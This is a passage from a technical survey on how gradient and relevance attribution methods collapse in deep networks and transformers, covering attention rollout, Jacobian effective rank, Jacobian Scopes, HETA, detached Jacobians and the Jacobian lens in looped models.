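z⁺ rule: (0.7, 0) and (0.3, 1)

where each pair is a row. After ten layers, the gradients of the two outputs have shrunk to about 5% of their original length but are 104° apart. The z⁺ maps are less than 2° apart, and both assign at least 97% of the relevance to the second unit.

Setting the early first unit to zero lowers the second output by 0.053, compared with 0.013 for the early second unit. The first unit therefore affects that output about four times as much, so the z⁺ rule is wrong to give it no relevance.

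If all the weights were positive and all the units active, the matrices multiplied to compute the gradient would also be non-negative, so the gradient would collapse by the same theorem. That collapse would correctly describe how the network responds.

Sixt and colleagues write that the gradient does not converge to rank one. That is true of the networks they tested, but over a long enough horizon the gap between Lyapunov exponents can make the exact gradient collapse too. Width is a likely reason it doesn't collapse at the depths they tested. By the estimate given earlier for large random networks, the top two exponents of a network with 512 units differ by about 0.001, so after 16 layers the second direction is still 98% as strong as the first. A trained classifier may have larger gaps, but they would have to be much larger for the gradient to collapse this early. ResNet-50, the other large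 network in the tests, also has skip connections, which add the identity matrix to each block's Jacobian.

Width has the opposite effect on non-negative matrices. If the entries are absolute values of independent Gaussian numbers, a 64 × 64 matrix stretches its leading direction about 11 times as much as a typical direction at right angles to it, and a 512 × 512 matrix about 30 times as much. The contributions of the positive entries add up along the leading direction and largely cancel along the others.

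### Mixed rules and the dispute over the tests

Relevance propagation researchers had already noticed that their maps depended too little on the class. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) recommended a composite method that uses a rule close to gradient times input in the fully connected layers near the output and an α-β rule in the convolutional layers below. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the α-β rule on its own highlighted the same areas for both animals, while the composite maps separated them.

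Sixt and colleagues tested this remedy and found that it only moves the start of the collapse. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers can make one region of the map brighter than another, but once the α-β rule applies, they cannot change which details appear within a region. In ResNet-50, the composite method still collapsed across the whole image, because an averaging layer sends the same relevance vector to every position.

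Coarse localization is still useful. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that composite maps did well on grids of pictures from different classes, even when the convolutional layers counted almost only positive contributions. A map can succeed on this test by picking out the right picture in the grid, which the fully connected layers can do, even if it gets the details inside that picture wrong.

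This compromise is harder to make in a recurrent network. In a classifier, the composite method confines the α-β rule to a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network applies the same layer at every step, so a z⁺ rule in that layer adds another non-negative matrix to the product for each step back in time. Sixt and colleagues expect such rules to converge in recurrent networks, but they did not test this. The theorem does not cover MambaLRP or the LSTM rule of Arras and colleagues, because both keep the signs.

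Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, instead subtract the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. This recovers the lost distinction between classes, as subtracting exact gradients does. But with the z⁺ rule, the size of the difference depends on how fast the rule discards information, so it does not show how large the effect is.

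The most substantial reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), disputes the randomization test. Its authors include several of the original developers of LRP. They prove that when the test measures how much a map changes, unrelated noise gets the best possible scores, so the test favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomization, because strongly active units tend to contribute strongly whatever the weights above them. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of equal size, random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. In a ResNet-34, randomizing a layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the old ones because the skip connection still carried most of the signal.

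In their own test, Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images with blurred patches. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the resulting drop in the class score better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change under randomization, and Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a way to check whether a map changes at all. But their objections do not explain why two classes get the same map from the same unaltered network, or why random relevance vectors become parallel. The blurring result is compatible with both findings because most of these photographs show one main object, and a map that outlines that object can predict the effect of blurring without depending on the class.

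Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) report in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that relevance maps for bird species almost always highlight the head or upper body. They therefore compute a separate map for each important channel, such as one that responds to red spots, and use example images to illustrate what the channel detects. These examples add information that no single heat map contains. Head-centred maps alone do not show collapse, however, because a classifier may really rely on heads.

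### Attention rollout and the first token

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, also multiplies non-negative matrices. In each transformer layer, attention replaces a token's vector with a weighted average over tokens and adds the result to the old vector. The weights form a matrix A whose rows add up to one. Rollout represents the addition by averaging A with the identity matrix, and multiplies over L layers:

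R = ½(I + A_L) ⋯ ½(I + A₂) · ½(I + A₁)

The row of R for a token is supposed to show how much each input token contributed to it. Rollout cannot distinguish classes because it uses no output gradient, but its product of attention matrices can also lose the difference between tokens.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this loss with the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the largest total difference between two rows of R. If κ is small, the rows are nearly identical and R is close to rank one. In their transformers for predicting age from blood chemistry, κ fell with depth. They say that rollout describes attention but is not a faithful attribution, because it leaves out most of what a layer computes.

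The Dobrushin coefficient κ of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, and each layer satisfies κ(½(I + A)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A)). Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, points out that a small bound proves that the rows have nearly merged, but a large one doesn't prove that they are still distinct. For example, if two tokens attend only to each other, the bound is 1, even though averaging A with the identity makes their rows identical in a single step.

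In a causal language model, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the common profile is known in advance. The first token can attend only to itself. Follow the last token's weight back through the layers: some of it moves to earlier tokens at each layer, none moves to later ones, and whatever reaches the first token stays there. If every token gives the first one at least a share ε of its attention, and attention counts for a fraction λₜ of layer t, the weight left on all other tokens is at most

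(1 − ελ₁)(1 − ελ₂) ⋯ (1 − ελ_L)

With λₜ fixed at ½, as in rollout, this goes to zero as layers are added.

The collapse can be fast. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. One step of attention halves the average distance to the first token, so a rollout layer multiplies that distance by ¾. For token 256, the average distance after 32 layers is 0.03 positions, so the first token has at least 97% of the weight.

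Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved the exponential convergence for attention without the identity term. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but does not prevent it. If all tokens can see a shared prefix, the weight collapses onto the whole prefix rather than the first token. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derived the same first-token limit with the identity term, assuming equal attention weights in every layer.

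Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues tested the prediction on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026). They compared rollout with the average gradient size at each position by measuring how far weight would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to turn one profile into the other.

| Rollout | Mean distance from the gradient profile |
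|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Fixed half share for attention | 0.60 |
| Share measured in each layer | 0.09 |

In Falcon-RW-7B, one of the models, attention-only rollout collapsed onto the first token, while the gradient profile was U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle. The measured version of rollout estimates attention's share, λₜ, from the sizes of the attention update and the vectors it is added to. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, rollout collapses if the λₜ sum to infinity and keeps some weight on later tokens if the sum is finite. Since the models' own gradients did not show the first-token collapse, it comes largely from giving attention too large a share.

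A test that blanked out tokens instead of computing gradients supported the comparison. But the good match is for profiles averaged over many texts. For the models with the ALiBi position scheme, the rollout used attention weights with all the content removed, so it can predict where influential tokens tend to be, but it is identical for every text of the same length.

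## Transformer layers, where training narrows sensitivity to a few directions

Attention rollout covers only the mixing of tokens, which is a small part of what a transformer layer computes. The layer's Jacobian covers the rest as well. Each token has a vector, called its residual stream, to which every layer adds an update:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ))

The Jacobian of layer ℓ is J(ℓ) = I + ∂f_ℓ/∂h(ℓ). If we treat the layers as time steps, we can multiply their Jacobians and count how many directions the product does not shrink to near zero.

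Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) did this for three language models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, using 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They divided each squared singular value of the product by the sum of the squares to get shares pᵢ, and defined the effective rank as exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). If k directions are equally strong and the others vanish, the effective rank is k.

| Model | Layers | Dimensions | Effective rank of the whole stack |
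|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 2,560 | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 32 | 4,096 | about 42 |
| OLMo 3 7B, before training | 32 | 4,096 | about 326 |

Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, and most of the drop to 6.7 happens in the early layers. Trained and untrained OLMo differ only in their weights, so comparing them shows that training causes much of the collapse. Fernando and Guitchounts describe OLMo's fall as two orders of magnitude, but 326 to 42 is a factor of about eight. The true factor may be larger, because the calculation for Llama and for OLMo's full products kept only the 512 strongest directions at each step, which capped these effective ranks at 512.

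Depth alone would not cause this much collapse in a network this wide. The earlier approximation for large random networks gives an effective rank of about 330 for 4,096 units after 32 steps.

An effective rank of 7 still allows some sensitivity along the other 4,089 directions. If each singular value were smaller than the previous one by a constant factor, an effective rank of 6.7 would leave the tenth direction 16% as strong as the first. An output that barely depends on the leading directions could still have a gradient along the tenth.

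### Removing the non-normality

Fernando and Guitchounts then asked whether the collapse comes from the eigenvalues of the Jacobians or from their non-normality. They used the Schur decomposition, which writes a matrix as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Q converts coordinates to a new set of perpendicular axes, and Q* converts them back. Λ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues. N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal and is zero exactly when J is normal.

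The small matrix from the first section, with rows (0.7, 1.2) and (0, 0.2), already has this form, and the only nonzero entry of its N is 1.2. Setting that entry to zero keeps the eigenvalues at 0.7 and 0.2 but changes the singular values from 1.4 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.2. The effective rank rises from 1.03 to 1.31.

They made the same change in every layer and multiplied the altered matrices. They also tried doubling N.

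| Model | N removed | N as trained | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |

In untrained OLMo, the changes made almost no difference. The size of N does not explain the result either, because replacing N in Llama with a random matrix of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216. Keeping N but giving each layer random axes raised it to only 16.5 in Llama, but to 305 in OLMo. The triangular pattern of N is therefore nearly enough to produce the collapse in Llama, while the collapse in OLMo also depends on the axes it learned.

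Non-normality accounts for much of the collapse, but an effective rank of 45 is still only about 1% of Llama's dimensions. The surgery also changes only a chain of matrices, not the language model itself, so it doesn't show whether Llama could work without its non-normality.

### Averaged Jacobians and isolated tokens

For the surgery, Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian over the 1,000 samples before multiplying. They do not specify whether they also did this for the main products. Gemma's effective rank is 5.9 in both analyses, which suggests that they did, but OLMo's differs between the two (42 and 55.5).

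An attribution explains the output for one text, but a Jacobian averaged over several texts can have a higher or lower rank than the Jacobian for any one of them. Suppose the Jacobian is diag(1, 1) for one text and diag(1, −1) for another, where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix that is zero elsewhere. Each has two equally strong directions, but their average is diag(1, 0), which has one. If the Jacobians are instead diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), each has one direction and their average has two.

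If the effective rank were low for each text, most changes to a token's vector would barely affect that text's final state. But the averaged product can have a low effective rank even if every text has many strong directions, as long as those directions differ between texts and cancel in the average.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) avoids the cancellation by averaging JᵀJ instead of J, where J is the Jacobian from one layer to the output scores. In both examples above, this gives an effective rank of 2. This rank measures how many directions matter across a collection of texts, which can be more than matter in any one of them. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes exact Jacobians for individual tokens in four language models, on 96 prompts, along with their average, which the averaged-Jacobian lens uses. Comparing the effective rank of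 such an average with those of the individual Jacobians would show how much averaging changes the effective rank.

Fernando and Guitchounts made a second choice that has larger consequences for attribution. They passed the last token's vector at each layer through an isolated copy of that layer, as if the text contained only one token. Attention then gives that token all the weight. In the running model, the last token may give most of its attention to other tokens, and changing its vector also changes the attention weights. The Jacobians are exact for the isolated layers, but they include no path from an earlier word to the output.

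### Why few directions can still credit many tokens

Let x(t) be the input vector of token t, y the final state at the last position, and Jₜ = ∂y/∂x(t) the Jacobian that connects them through the whole model. Each token has its own Jₜ. In the most extreme collapse, every Jₜ keeps a single direction:

Jₜ = σₜ uₜ vₜᵀ

If r is the gradient of an output with respect to y, the gradient at token t has length σₜ|uₜ·r|. This length can be large for one token, several or all of them. The rank of Jₜ limits which changes to a token's vector affect the output, but not how many tokens affect it.

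Different outputs can also still have different explanations. With two tokens, let u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and σ₁ = σ₂ = 1. Only the first token receives attribution for an output with r = (1, 0), and only the second does for one with r = (0, 1). The token rankings are identical for all outputs only if every uₜ points in the same direction u. The scores are then σₜ|u·r|, and r affects only the common factor |u·r|.

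Attention can keep the uₜ distinct, because the last token can attend to an earlier one at any layer. Information it receives at layer 30 passes through only the remaining layers, which in Llama preserve hundreds of directions, while information it receives at the first layer passes through nearly the whole collapsed product.

### Jacobian Scopes

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compute token scores from the full Jₜ, with all attention paths intact. They choose a direction v in the space of final states and score each token by |vᵀJₜ|, the largest change along v that a small change of fixed length in x(t) can cause. One backward pass gives all the token scores. The three variants of the method differ only in their choice of v.

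The Semantic Scope explains the score of one candidate next word, so v is that word's row of the output matrix W. The Semantic Scope is the length of the plain gradient.

The Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution p over next words. The natural measure of a change in p is the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the actual input is therefore zero, and the leading term for a small change δ in x(t) is quadratic:

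½ δᵀJₜᵀF Jₜδ, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

This term contains only first derivatives of the network, and F can be computed directly from the predicted probabilities. The Fisher Scope sets v to the leading eigenvector of F, the direction in which a small change to y alters the distribution most.

The Temperature Scope explains how confident the prediction is. Lengthening y without changing its direction multiplies all word scores by the same factor and sharpens the distribution, so v is y divided by its length. Liu and colleagues recommend this variant for number sequences, where several neighboring values may be equally good continuations.

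In LLaMA-3.2 1B, the Semantic Scope traced the word "liberal" as a description of a person to "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South". The two candidate words had different influential tokens, so the token rankings had not fully collapsed, though this is only one example.

The main tests used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In LAMBADA, the models had to predict the last word of a story passage, which people can guess only from the wider context. In IWSLT2017, they had to predict the last word of the English translation of a German sentence. Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table shows the size of the combined drop for three of the twelve settings. Larger values indicate more faithful scores.

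| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

The best Scope significantly beat the best established method in 10 of the 12 settings. One result was unclear, and the Scope lost in the Gemma setting shown in the table. The margins in the LLaMA models were only 3–5%. The comparison also slightly favors the Scopes, because it chooses the best of three Scopes but the best of only two established gradient methods on the same passages.

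The gap between the gradient methods and random removal is more important here, and it is often fourfold or more. Gradients in trained transformers identify tokens whose complete removal matters, even though removal is a much larger change than a derivative describes.

The Fisher and Temperature Scopes do not use the correct word, yet in most settings they matched or beat the methods that do. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on most. Collapse would produce the same result, because if all uₜ were parallel, any choice of v would give the same ranking. The correct word may also have had most of the probability in many passages, so explaining the distribution amounted to explaining that word. We could distinguish these possibilities by computing the scores for several unrelated words at the same position and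 comparing the rankings.

A second round of tests replaced tokens with padding tokens instead of zeros. A Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 settings, but for Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA every gradient method scored 0.80 or 0.81, so that setting hardly distinguishes them.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are local and linear and do not identify the internal circuits responsible. Early tokens can also get high scores because they are attention sinks, tokens that attract attention whatever their content. Liu and colleagues think Gemma's alternation of local and global attention may explain its unusual result.

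### HETA and the value of second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that first derivatives miss too much and add second ones. Their score for token t is

Mₜ(βSₜ + γKₜ)

where β and γ are weights. Mₜ is a version of attention rollout that follows paths ending at the predicted word and takes into account the size of what attention passes on. Sₜ measures the curvature of the word's log-probability with respect to the token's vector. Kₜ is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the token, so HETA includes an intervention on every token it scores.

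On GPT-J 6B, they compared token rankings with the effects of patching, which replaces a token's internal contributions with those from another run.

| Method | Rank correlation with patching | Top-ten tokens with a negligible effect |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 12% |
| HETA without the rollout factor | 0.53 | 27% |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 30% |
| Plain gradients | 0.41 | 35% |

Results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar. The gradient's 0.41 suggests that it is unreliable for exact rankings. But HETA also uses masking and rollout, so the comparison does not show how much second derivatives help. A better test compares HETA with a version that replaces the curvature term with squared gradients and leaves the rest unchanged. The curvature term raises the score on a deletion test from 0.52 to 0.61, but nearly doubles the time for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, from 240 to 455 seconds.

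Much of HETA's apparent lead depends on the metric. On a benchmark of long-range word associations, HETA scores 10.3 and integrated gradients scores 1.87 on one soft-masking measure, but their scores on ordinary deletion are 0.60 and 0.52. Pramanik and colleagues also measure how much attribution falls on relevant sentences. This score cannot exceed 1 as defined, but they report values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA, so the reported values cannot match the definition.

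The theoretical argument also has a gap, because adding curvature does not help with one of its own examples of gradient failure. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at x₁ = x₂ = 0, the slope is zero although a larger input would change the output. The second derivative is also zero there, as in the saturated tanh unit.

Their estimate of Sₜ also uses only the curvature within a single token's vector. It leaves out the second derivatives that connect two tokens, where the interaction between "not" and "bad" in the sentiment networks would appear.

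### An exact linear map for one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, takes a different approach and computes a "detached" Jacobian. During the backward pass, it treats three nonlinear parts of each layer as constants: the attention weights, the scaling factor in the normalization, and the nonlinear factor in the activation function. The forward computation stays the same. Since the remaining operations are linear and have no added constants, the final state is a sum with one matrix per input token:

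y = J₁⁺x(1) + J₂⁺x(2) + ⋯

In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum reproduces the model's actual output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶.

MambaLRP freezes the SiLU activation function in the same way. At x = 2, the frozen slope is 0.88 but the true slope is 1.09, so raising x to 2.1 raises the output by 0.11, not the 0.09 that the frozen slope predicts. The detached Jacobian exactly accounts for the output's value but does not describe how the output responds to changes in the input. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian holds only at the input where it was computed and can be very different a short distance away. It also gives a token no credit for redirecting attention to another token.

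Exact reconstruction is weaker evidence for the detached Jacobian than it seems. For any function with output y at a single nonzero input x, the rank-one matrix yxᵀ/|x|² also reproduces y exactly. A better reason to trust the detached Jacobian is that it follows the model's own computation.

Golden finds that these matrices have very few strong directions. For Llama 3.2 3B, Fernando and Guitchounts put the figure at about 1 to 3, using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. They regard the agreement with their own results as strong evidence that the narrowing is real. One method freezes the nonlinear parts and the other removes the other tokens, so a shared flaw is less likely.

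The leading directions also correspond to recognizable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these include "most", "bridge" and "Golden", depending on the model. The directions are therefore related to the text and its likely continuation, unlike the heat maps in the section on altered backpropagation rules, which looked the same for every class.

In a small pilot, Golden mixed the output of a detached Jacobian computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer while the model continued other prompts. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon. The matrix evidently carries the concept, but the pilot did not test whether its weak directions matter.

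### Missing influence or a model that responds to little

A low effective rank could mean that gradients fail to capture most of what a transformer uses. It could also mean that the model responds to only a few kinds of change in each token, in which case the gradient correctly omits the others.

Fernando and Guitchounts lean toward the second reading when they write that the bottleneck limits how many independent features can travel from the input to the output. This limit does not follow from a Jacobian, because a transformer, like the one-unit tanh network, could transmit a feature through a direction that its Jacobian barely contains. Different texts can also use different directions, and attention can bring in features from other tokens along the way.

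*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* similarly calls a direction "causally inert" if the Jacobian maps it to zero. This shows only that very small changes along that direction have no first-order effect.

A low effective rank does not show that information is lost. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different inputs always lead to different internal states. Both results can hold at once. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0.001) has an effective rank of almost exactly 1, yet we can recover any input from its output. The weak direction still contains the information, but at a scale where it has little effect on the model's prediction of the next word.

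For whole tokens, the deletion tests support the second reading. If gradients missed most of what these models use, deleting the tokens they rank highest would not have so much more effect than deleting random ones. The patching results show that the rankings still contain many errors. Zhang and Wang found that most curvature lies downstream of an activation, which suggests one source of these errors.

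But deleting a token changes its vector along both strong and weak directions, so these tests cannot show whether the weak ones matter. We could test this by replacing a word with a plausible alternative, separating the change in its vector into a part along the leading directions of Jₜ and a remainder, and rerunning the model with each part alone. If the remainder hardly changes the prediction, the model is insensitive to it, as the gradient indicated. If the remainder changes the prediction about as much as the full replacement does, the low rank reflects a limitation of the derivative.

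## Looped transformers, where averaged Jacobians fade after a few loops

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a word. Each pass starts from the previous pass's hidden state, as in a recurrent network, but all the passes work on the same text. The state consists of continuous vectors instead of a chosen word, so gradients can travel back through every loop.

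Most of the evidence comes from two models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48-layer stack 4 times, for 192 layer applications. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that it can repeat any number of times, and two closing layers. With 16 recurrences of the core, it has 68 layer applications. Ouro is trained on its word predictions after every loop, while Huginn is trained only on its final one. Unlike Ouro, Huginn also feeds the output of its opening layers into the core again at every recurrence.

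Researchers have mostly measured influence in these two models with Jacobians averaged over many prompts. Averaging can remove an influence that is present in each prompt's gradient, so we have to distinguish this effect from decay and collapse.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to find out which words an internal state disposes a model to say. For each layer ℓ, they compute one matrix,

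M(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onward. Multiplying a state by M(ℓ), normalizing it and applying the model's output matrix gives every word a score. Replacing M(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the older logit lens, which treats the state as if it were already at the last layer.

Averaging the Jacobian over prompts is meant to isolate the model's general tendency to say a word. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes that tendency with the particular use the model is making of the concept. Interventions support the result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, the lens gave "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to "Rugby". Over many such trials, the new item was among the model's five most likely words 88% of the time.

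In a replication attempt on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. The logit lens ranked the model's own next word higher at all 11 layers in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium model, where the two practically tied at the other layer. This is partly unsurprising, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting the next word through most of the network, which they consider a feature because the lens is meant to reveal intermediate concepts. But on GPT-2 it also did worse on words up to five positions further on, where averaging over later positions should help. The replication did not test unspoken intermediate concepts. It used at most 150 sequences, though Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough to beat the logit lens on such concepts in Sonnet 4.5.

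In the replication, leaving the first 16 positions of each sequence out of the average improved the correct word's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to 1,900, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to about 400. A few unusual positions had apparently dominated the average.

### Jacobians that cancel in the average

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, extended the lens to looped models by "virtual unrolling", which treats each application of a layer as a separate layer. For example, layer 10 of Ouro becomes layers 10, 58, 106 and 154 of a 192-layer network. Automatic differentiation then gives the exact Jacobian between any two unrolled layers for each prompt, and they averaged these Jacobians over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens.

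Huginn's code can produce false zeros because it runs some recurrences without recording gradients. If we pass it a plain number of recurrences, it runs all of them this way, and every Jacobian through the core comes out as exactly zero, with no error message.

Wang and Reid compare Jacobians across distances by dividing each norm by √d, where d is the number of dimensions, so that the identity matrix has size 1. In Ouro, single-prompt Jacobians close to the target state have a size of about 1.3 to 1.5, and the averaged Jacobian is 1.24 one layer before the target. Over more than one loop, the averaged Jacobian shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.3. The averaged Jacobian also shrinks without looping. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 separate layers, it falls to 0.46 over 39 layers, which is within Ouro's range at the same distance.

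Wang and Reid attribute the fading to cancellation between the Jacobians of different prompts, which are similar over short distances but differ over long ones. Averaging removed single directions in the previous section's examples, but it can also remove every direction. For example, Jacobians that rotate a plane by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° each preserve all lengths and angles, but their average is the zero matrix.

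In general, we can split each prompt's Jacobian into a part S that all prompts share and a remainder R that averages to zero. The mean squared size of the single Jacobians is then

|S|² + average of |R|²

and averaging over enough prompts leaves only S. If single Jacobians still had a size of 1.4 beyond one loop, an average of size 0.2 would mean that S accounts for 2% of the squared size and that cancellation removes the rest. If the single Jacobians had themselves shrunk to 0.2, nothing would have cancelled. Wang and Reid do not report single-prompt sizes at this distance, so the exact share of cancellation is unknown. Their interventions on Ouro make a large share plausible, because they show that states in one loop strongly affect answers two loops later.

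*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* describes the cancellation more precisely. The effect of a direction in the averaged map is the product of three factors:

average growth × agreement across positions × agreement across prompts

Growth is the average length of the direction's effect in single Jacobians, and each agreement factor lies between 0 and 1. The leading direction of an averaged Jacobian need not be the dominant mode of any of the Jacobians in the average. Suppose direction A triples in length in every prompt but ends up reversed in 40% of them, while direction B always keeps 0.8 of its length and never reverses. In the average, A has an effect of 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 and B has an effect of 0.8. The averaged Jacobian therefore ranks B above A, although A's effect is almost four times as large as B's in every prompt.

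The paper tests this on two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by hidden variables. A visible "key" determined whether the next token showed a variable's true value or its opposite. As predicted, the lens ranked the variables by how consistent their tokens' meanings were. But for a variable that the key reversed half the time, agreement across prompts was much higher than the zero predicted by the theory. The paper suggests that transformers may tend to process information in ways that don't depend on context. In four real language models, the singular values of averaged Jacobians differed clearly from those of individual Jacobians.

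To explain a single output, the remedy is to skip the averaging and backpropagate through that output's prompt. This doesn't help against a dominant mode, because the mode acts within each prompt.

### "Italy" at the loop boundary

Wang and Reid traced one concept through Ouro using the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". For each loop, they used a lens targeting the end of that loop. In the middle layers of loop 1, the lens gave only words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy", which is not in the prompt, appeared in loop 2 and remained in loops 3 and 4.

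They then tested whether an averaged map could carry the concept from one state to another that also contained it.

| Averaged map | Layers apart | Cosine similarity of states | Does "Italy" arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to the end | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

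Across the boundary, the "Italy" component fell to about a tenth of its strength in the actual loop-3 state and no longer stood out from control concepts. The state as a whole kept 27% to 46% of its size. Distance alone probably doesn't explain this, since the Qwen map covers a similar distance, has a lower overall similarity and still carries the concept.

Wang and Reid attribute the fading to Ouro's training, which requires every loop to end in a state that predicts the next word directly. They argue that each loop therefore converts its results into a word-like format, and the next loop converts them back nonlinearly. They use Huginn as a control because its training does not score the end of each recurrence and its answers stay readable throughout. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Huginn regenerates its answers from the input at every recurrence.

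Loop 2 still affects the answer even though the concept does not cross. In 192 trials, Wang and Reid exchanged one concept for another inside Ouro. The answer changed to match in 38% of trials when they maintained the exchange through loops 2 to 4, and in 21% when they made it only in loop 2. In the trials that failed with loop 2 alone, the later loops partly undid the change. The new answer had typically climbed to rank 7 by the end of loop 2, then fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4 while the original answer returned to first place.

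This repair depends on the size of the change. When Wang and Reid removed only the direction of the prompt's key concept in loop 2, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they removed the ten lens directions that best reconstructed each state, only 6 stayed correct. Removing ten random word directions, even in all three later loops, left 37 correct. A near-zero gradient along the concept's direction would therefore correctly predict the effect of removing that direction, but not the damage from removing the ten lens directions.

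Computing the Jacobian across the boundary for the riddle alone would show whether averaging removed "Italy". If that Jacobian doesn't carry the concept either, the conversion between loops is too nonlinear for even an exact derivative to describe.

### Huginn's horizon of two recurrences

In Huginn, each averaged lens works only for the last one or two recurrences before its target. For a prompt asking for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first at recurrences 2 and 3 with a lens aimed at recurrence 4, at recurrence 7 with one aimed at 8, and at recurrences 10 and 11 with one aimed at 12. The answer was present almost from the start, but the lenses aimed at recurrences 8 and 12 did not rank it first that early.

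Ignoring this limit can create a false trend. When Wang and Reid used only four targets, the number of readable concepts seemed to grow with depth, and 32 layers seemed to contain none of the words they were tracking. When they added a target at the end of every recurrence, words appeared at every layer and the rise across the core disappeared. The same problem could affect ordinary transformers. Gurnee and colleagues found little readable content in roughly the first third of the layers, and they leave open whether the content is absent or those layers are too far from the final one for the lens to work.

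Two interventions tested whether Huginn itself loses information from earlier recurrences. In the first, Wang and Reid stopped feeding the opening layers' output into the loop from recurrence 8 onward. The correct answer had a median rank of 11 until then, but fell to 2,749 at recurrence 8 and soon to about 40,000, which is chance level. In the second, they reduced this input to a quarter of its strength for only the last four recurrences, which changed the predicted next word in all eight test prompts.

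Removing the input creates a situation that never occurred in training, so the collapse could reflect malfunction rather than forgetting. The other intervention avoids this problem by replacing the input with one from a prompt that differs by one word. Wang and Reid tested three pairs of prompts in both directions, starting the replacement at different recurrences. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the replacement began at recurrence 12. The old answer faded within about two recurrences, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

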